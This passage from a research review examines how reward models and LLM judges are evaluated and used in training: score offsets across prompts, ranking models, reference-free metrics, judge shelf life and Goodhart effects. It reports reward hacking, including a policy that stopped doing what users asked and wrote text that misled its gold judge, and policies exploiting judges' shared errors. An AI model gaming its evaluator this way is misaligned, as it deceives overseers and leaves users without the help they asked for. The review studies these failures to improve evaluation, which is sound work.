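However, when Liu and colleagues read the output of a high-scoring Llama policy trained with the 4B judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the gold judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this behavior did not help. The same policy also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The study is good evidence that agreement on fixed responses doesn't predict results in training, but it doesn't show that reasoning judges produce better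 models. Other gains on Arena-Hard, including those from training with CE-RM, also call for caution unless people have read the responses.

The comparison had the opposite result in creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used as its gold judge a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict, without reasoning, which of two Reddit stories got more votes. On pairs of human-written stories, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that didn't reason, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

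Raychev and colleagues then used each smaller judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and Direct Preference Optimization made the preferred story more likely. They ranked the policies by Elo ratings based on the gold judge's verdicts. Policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and in five of these the gap was clearly larger than the margin of error. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. The exception was the smallest policy, which rated 35 points higher when trained with the reasoning judge, a gap well within the margin of error.

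Partway through its own training, one reasoning judge chose the same story as the gold judge 79.2% of the time. A later version agreed more often, 82.3% of the time, but trained a worse policy. Larger judges did train better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Among judges that did not reason, one with 14 billion parameters took a 4-billion-parameter policy to a peak of 1719, compared with 1488 for one with 4 billion parameters.

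The result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges that answered immediately learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The ratings also may not reflect what readers would prefer. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks, it chose the story from the policy trained without reasoning 42 times, close to half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy began with the same line.

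The studies disagree less than their main results suggest. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning also led to reward hacking, and the reasoning judges in the creative-writing study were trained that way. In both studies, the most successful judges worked like the gold judge, reasoning when it reasoned and answering immediately when it did. A policy trained by such a judge may earn high scores from the gold judge partly because the two judges share weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that on unfamiliar stories their judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from, which the gold judge may share.

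### An experiment with human graders

A convincing test would need people to grade the policies, because a model did the grading in nearly all of these training experiments. Researchers could start with a dozen or more judges and record each one's benchmark accuracy, its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and its reward variance. They would then train several policies with each judge, repeating each run, and have people compare responses from several stages of training without knowing which judge was used. These comparisons would show which of the three measurements best predicts a good policy, and whether the prediction still holds late in training.

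The policies should come from different model families. If the same judges produced the best results for all of them, developers could choose a judge from a single ranking. If the ranking changed between policies, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiments, developers would have to test each judge on the model they planned to train.

Isolating the effect of reasoning would take a smaller experiment. Researchers could train both kinds of judge by the same method, such as imitating a gold judge's output, but include the gold judge's reasoning for only one kind. If people still preferred the policies trained with one kind of judge, neither the training method nor a resemblance to the gold judge could easily explain the difference.

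## Whether one judge can measure quality across prompts, tasks and models

A reward model's average score gives a developer an easy way to estimate how good a newly trained model is, but what the average means depends on what the developer compares it with. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an unknown constant $f(x)$ in the score of every response to prompt $x$. Even a judge that makes no mistakes therefore returns $s(x,y) = q(x,y) + f(x)$, where $q$ is quality on a common scale.

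Suppose models A and B answer the same $n$ prompts with responses $a_i$ and $b_i$. The constants cancel in the difference between their average scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i,a_i) - s(x_i,b_i)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[q(x_i,a_i) - q(x_i,b_i)\big].$$

Here is an example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Constant | A's quality | B's quality | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
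| Recipe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Legal question | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.75 |

A leads by 0.25 on both quality and score. But if A had answered only the recipe request and B only the legal question, A would have led by 5.5 points on score, when the true difference in quality is 0.5. Judging by its scores, A also seems 6 points better at recipes than at law, when the real difference is 1. Testing each model on a large random sample from the same pool of prompts would reduce the error in comparing models, because the constants would average out, but using identical prompts removes it.

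A single cut-off score also fails. If a developer accepts every response that scores above 0, recipes pass when their quality is above −3, but legal answers pass only when their quality is above 2. B's recipe passes and its legal answer fails, although the legal answer is better.

Even when models answer identical prompts, averaging their scores gives more weight to prompts on which raters agree, because a Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently raters prefer one response. If 95% of raters prefer one mathematics answer and 60% prefer one poem, the gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4, so one win in mathematics outweighs seven in poetry. A developer who doesn't want this weighting can count wins instead of averaging scores.

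### Putting every prompt on one scale

Reward models score responses to some kinds of prompt lower than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared average scores across groups of prompts for seventeen published models. One of them, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, scored responses to the longer half of single-turn prompts 0.32 standard deviations lower than responses to the shorter half. When a generic instruction replaced the prompts, the gap shrank to 0.14, so more than half of it depended on the prompt. Long prompts may be harder to answer well, in which case part of the gap is correct. But a single cut-off score would reject more responses to long prompts, and a developer couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the extra rejections were justified.

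Ordinary benchmarks don't detect the problem because they only compare responses to the same prompt. *WildReward* (2026) measures the probability that an acceptable response outscores an unacceptable one when the two may answer different prompts. Suppose a good and a bad recipe score 5 and 4, and a good and a bad legal answer score −1 and −2. The judge ranks both pairs correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 100%. But it ranks only three of the four pairings of a good response with a bad one correctly, because the bad recipe outscores the good legal answer.

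*WildReward* trains a reward model to place each response on one ordered scale, using signals from real conversations, and reports that its scores are more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models. This kind of training may make a model worse at choosing the better of two responses. In a comparison of small models by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, regression, which fits each score to an absolute target, was worse at this than Bradley–Terry training (69% against 73%), though it was better at telling matched prompts and responses from mismatched ones (96% against 91%).

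Another remedy is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. If raters compare recipes with legal answers, adding 5 to every legal answer's score changes the predicted probability that a rater prefers the recipe, so the comparisons can determine how the two sets of scores relate. Sun and colleagues proposed this in 2024, mainly because such comparisons might be easier to label. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and raters make more mistakes when the difference in quality is small. In one of their examples, the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, their formula predicts that raters will label 72.5% of pairs from different prompts correctly.

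The tests used six language models and 40,000 comparisons per reward model. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses from a set of 500 than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality and mostly disappeared when their quality differed widely.

These results don't show that the scores became comparable across prompts, because selecting the best of 500 responses to one prompt uses only their order. The labels also came from another reward model, which can compare any two responses because it gives each one a number. A person, though, may not know whether a good risotto recipe is better than a fair answer about tenancy law. Raters might also disagree about whether to judge how well each response did its job or how much the job mattered. Cross-prompt comparison works if a single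 scale of value exists and people's choices follow it, an assumption that *Reviving The Classics* (2025) makes explicit. The paper adds that value might change so sharply from prompt to prompt that what a reward model learns about one is little help in scoring another.

Some scores can be compared across tasks. A well-calibrated probability that an answer is correct, for example, means the same thing for a geometry problem as for a history question. For open-ended requests, researchers could test whether a judge's scores are comparable by having experts in several fields mark responses as acceptable or not, then applying one cut-off to the judge's scores in every field. If the cut-off wrongly rejected 5% of acceptable recipes and 40% of acceptable legal answers, it would not represent the same standard of quality in both fields.

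### Ranking models is easier than ranking responses, sometimes

A judge that is often wrong about single responses can still rank models correctly. Suppose model A gives the better response to 60% of prompts, and a judge picks the better response only 57% of the time, with random errors. It picks A's response in 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 51.4% of comparisons, a small lead that becomes clear after enough prompts. A second judge is biased toward model B's style. It is right on 90% of the prompts where B is better and 45% of those where A is better. Its accuracy is higher, at 63%, but it picks A's response in only 31% of comparisons, so it ranks the models wrongly however many prompts are used.

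In 2024, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* found real cases like these. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public arena that ranks language models by people's votes. The benchmark measures how often a judge agrees with individual votes and how well its ranking of 20 models correlates with the ranking from all the votes. On hard prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with 56.6% of votes, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.95. Eurus-RM-7B agreed with more votes (62.0%), but its correlation was 0.65. A baseline that the benchmark calls a naive verbosity model also agreed with more votes than the Skywork model (59.8%), but its correlation was 0.34.

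LMArena also used nine reward models to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 human votes comparing the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on single votes best predicted how popular its language model would be, while the rank correlation predicted almost nothing. Training depends on individual choices between responses, so a judge that is right only on average is of little help. Nine reward models are a small sample, although the results are based on human votes.

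Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, repeated the ranking test with current judges. Five language models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, with the responses in each comparison presented in both orders. They had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but rank the systems much as people did. The table gives each judge's kappa with individual votes, the number of system pairs it put in the wrong order (calculated from the reported rank correlations), and its record on the 23 pairs for which the human votes showed a clear winner.

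| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Clear winners named | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

The prediction failed because the typical judge fell short of the threshold that Han and Kim had set, although two judges ranked the systems almost as people did despite low agreement on single votes. The two best judges are cheap models that beat the larger Claude models. Their verdicts are closer to those of Arena voters but may not be correct more often, since a voter may prefer a confident wrong answer.

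Collecting more verdicts helps only if a judge's errors are random. Flash-Lite and Haiku each needed 25 verdicts to reach the human conclusion reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. Luna failed to reach it on 16 pairs with any number of verdicts tested, up to 100.

Without human votes, a developer might check one judge's ranking against that of a judge from another company. In this study, the check could at most flag doubtful pairs; it couldn't confirm the rest. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on the same one. Haiku and Luna agreed on a clear winner for only eight pairs and were right on seven. A developer who sees only that two judges agree can't tell whether they are like Haiku and Flash-Lite or like Haiku and Luna.

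*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines when judges' scores can reveal the right ranking of models without correct answers to compare them with. If responses are either right or wrong, the judge only needs to behave consistently across models. Suppose it accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. It then accepts a share $0.1 + 0.6p$ of the answers from a model that is right with probability $p$, so it always accepts a larger share from a better model. A judge that favors models from its own family does not meet this condition.

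With three or more levels of quality, a judge can treat all models consistently and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose it gives poor, fair and excellent responses average scores of 1, 2.9 and 3, when the correct scores are 1, 2 and 3. A model whose responses are half poor and half excellent should average 2, and it does. A model with 10% poor and 90% fair responses should average 1.9 but gets 2.71, so the judge wrongly ranks it above the first.

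### The argument against scoring without a reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that nobody should use reference-free scores to measure progress, even if the scores agree well with human judgments. They wrote about metrics for translation and summarization, but a text-only reward model takes the same inputs. The argument runs as follows:

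1. A text generator consists of a function that scores every possible output for an input, and a search for the output with the highest score.
2. A reference-free metric $M(x,y)$ also scores every possible output for an input. Adding a search turns it into a generator, $\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y M(x,y)$.
3. No system can score higher than this generator, so the metric already determines the best possible system before anyone builds one.
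4. Other systems score well when their outputs resemble the generator's. If a system writes something better, the metric marks it down for being different.

A metric that compares the output with a human reference doesn't have this problem, because a generator can't see the reference when it writes.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on three metrics. One of them, Prism-src, scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so an ordinary search with that model finds translations that Prism-src rates highly. In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both tomcat and hangover, and the search translated the phrase as "one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this wrong translation higher (−0.4) than the human one, which mentioned a hangover (−1.6).

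Deutsch and colleagues took candidate translations from an existing system and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings of translations. This raised the best German-to-English score from 0.347 to 0.478. For QuestEval, a summarization metric, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the sentence that raised the score most. The results beat every competing system on the metric they were built for, but often scored average or worse on metrics that use human references.

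Prism-src scored the human translations below all but one of the German-to-English systems, and QuestEval scored the human summaries below nearly all the summarization systems. COMET-QE was less biased against human writing, probably because its training data included people's ratings of human translations as well as machine ones.

To test the last step, the researchers used the output each metric scored highest as a reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. On average, this similarity correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores, 0.92 with COMET-QE's and 0.88 with QuestEval's.

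People did not rate the optimized outputs in these experiments, so the evidence that the outputs were poor comes from metrics that score text by its resemblance to human text. But a human summary isn't always better than a machine's. According to Deutsch and colleagues, an earlier study of Prism-src found no sign that it ranked systems too high because their outputs resembled the ones it scores highest. They reply that the bias exists even if that study didn't detect it distorting a ranking.

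The first three steps apply to every judge of the form $r(x,y)$, including today's reward models, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A program that checks formal proofs also takes only a statement and a proof, and in principle someone could use it to search all possible proofs for one it accepts. Yet it doesn't score a proof lower for being better than one found that way. A reference-free judge is biased against better work only where its scores are wrong, and checking a response is sometimes much easier than writing one. The metrics with the strongest bias relied on models that had learned to translate, or had learned what summaries in the same dataset contain. Most reward models learn from people's choices, as COMET-QE did, which should weaken the bias but not remove it.

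The warning about optimization applies more strongly now than in 2022. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, so every developer who trains a policy on a reward model runs a version of this experiment. Reward hacking occurs when the search finds the equivalent of the powerful cat.

References protect a judge less than the argument implies. A policy can't copy a hidden reference, but it can learn phrases that make a judge accept wrong answers whatever the reference contains. And if a language model wrote the reference, a better response can lose marks for differing from it, which follows from the fourth step of the argument.

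### General judges and specialists

Even a judge with no systematic bias may be good at one task and poor at another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges by kappa on three benchmarks and found that some moved several places between benchmarks. When the order of the responses changed, three of the 16 judges tested reversed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on difficult pairs as on ordinary chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed theirs less often on the difficult pairs than on the ordinary answers.

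A small specialist model can beat a large general one. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter reference-free translation metric from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark for translation. The benchmark's creators had concluded that hard pairs called for more sophisticated judges. The table shows how often each judge picked the translation that people had rated higher.

| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
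|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| CometKiwi | 59.0% | 68.0% | 59.0% | 86.0% |

CometKiwi was clearly the best judge of translations into Chinese, came close to the best for German and did much worse for English. So "translation" is too broad a category for choosing a judge. Language models are trained on far more English than any other language, which may explain why the general judges did better there.

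Gehrmann also asked language models whether a summary contained only claims that its source article supported. On 7,793 examples in several languages, a model trained for this task correlated at 0.59 with human judgments, and no prompted model exceeded 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, more than the 73% agreement between human raters, so they probably relied on similar features of the text. The trained model had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same benchmark and may have learned its annotators' habits. Newer general models may have caught up.

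Few developers have thousands of labels for a new task. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a specialist evaluator from about 80 human ratings or fewer than 100 reactions such as a thumbs up. A language model proposes criteria for the task, and the system adds suitable metrics from a library of 48, then fits weights so that the combination predicts the human feedback. The table compares this combination with the same language model prompted as a judge, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with human feedback.

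| Task | Qwen3-32B, prompted | Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics | GPT-4o mini, prompted | GPT-4o mini, AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

With Qwen3-32B, fitting the judge to the task made almost no difference for ordinary chatbot answers and helped most with code and product descriptions, where the general judge was worse at predicting what people wanted. Fitting can also fail. On the travel plans, a dataset of only 72 examples, the fitted metric with GPT-4o mini no longer correlated with the human ratings at all.

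Gehrmann argues that a reward model also encodes the policies of the organization that built it, such as which requests a model should refuse and what counts as offensive. If a user asks how to pick a lock, a company that makes homework helpers for children may want a refusal, while one that trains locksmiths wants detailed instructions. A reward model that suits one company's product would therefore misjudge responses for the other's. He concludes that such models are not comparable, which calls general reward-model benchmarks into question. The objection has less force for arithmetic or translation accuracy, where both companies would want the same verdict.

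### Judging models that didn't exist yet

A judge also has to score responses from models released after its training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with competition-style math problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They split nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. As in *RM-Bench*, the same model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solution in each test pair. They trained three language models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, each with three methods, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the correct solution whichever order the two appeared in.

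All nine judges trained on the weaker group's solutions did worse on the stronger group's solutions than on the weaker group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may be unrelated to the judges' training, because a strong model's wrong solution is often more convincing. A fairer comparison keeps the test the same and changes only the training data. Judges trained on the stronger group's solutions did better on that group than judges trained on the weaker group's in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

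Training judges on solutions from newer, stronger models did little harm to their performance on solutions from older, weaker ones. On the older solutions, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the weaker models. Developers can also update an existing judge without starting again. When Singh and colleagues continued training existing judges on the newer solutions, the drop in the judges' scores from weaker to stronger models' solutions shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

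The judges generalized less well to new problems than to new models. They were less accurate on solutions to unseen problems than on new solutions to problems from their training data in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points. A judge that has trained on a problem may remember its answer and use it as a reference, but on an unseen problem it has to do the mathematics itself. A developer who tests a judge on problems from its training data will therefore overestimate how well it measures a model on new ones.

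### Why the training judge shouldn't measure the result

Training a policy on a judge's scores will usually raise those scores, whether or not the responses improve by anyone else's standards. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we select the highest-scoring of 16 responses, its score will be about 2.5 above the mean on average. Only half of that, about 1.25, is a real improvement in quality. The other half is error, because selection favors overrated responses as much as good ones.

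A second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's would measure an average gain of 1.25, which is correct. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would measure a gain of about 1.87, which is still 50% too high. Training for many steps makes the problem worse, because the policy can learn to exploit errors that would almost never appear among 16 samples.

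Gehrmann makes the same point with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He wants research on metrics and reward models to share methods, but he warns against using the two interchangeably and against having every developer optimize for the same few benchmarks. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) keeps the two roles separate, using one reward model to guide a language model's writing and another, trained on different human preferences, to evaluate the result.

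Choosing a second judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, three judges in Han and Kim's study, come from different companies. On battles where all three named a winner, they all disagreed with the human voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But each battle had only one voter, and when that person makes an odd choice, all good judges disagree with it. Several votes per battle would show how much of the overlap comes from the judges' own errors.

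Researchers could test whether a separate judge is enough by scoring the same policy throughout training with the judge that trains it, several judges that play no part in training, and people who don't know which version of the policy wrote each response. The training judge's scores will almost certainly rise fastest. If the separate judges' scores rise and fall with the human ratings, developers can rely on those judges between occasional human checks. If the separate judges' scores keep rising after the human ratings have stopped, the judges share errors that the policy has learned to exploit, and adding more judges of the same kind won't reveal them. Including judges built from different base models and different preference data would show whether the shared errors come from the base models or the data.
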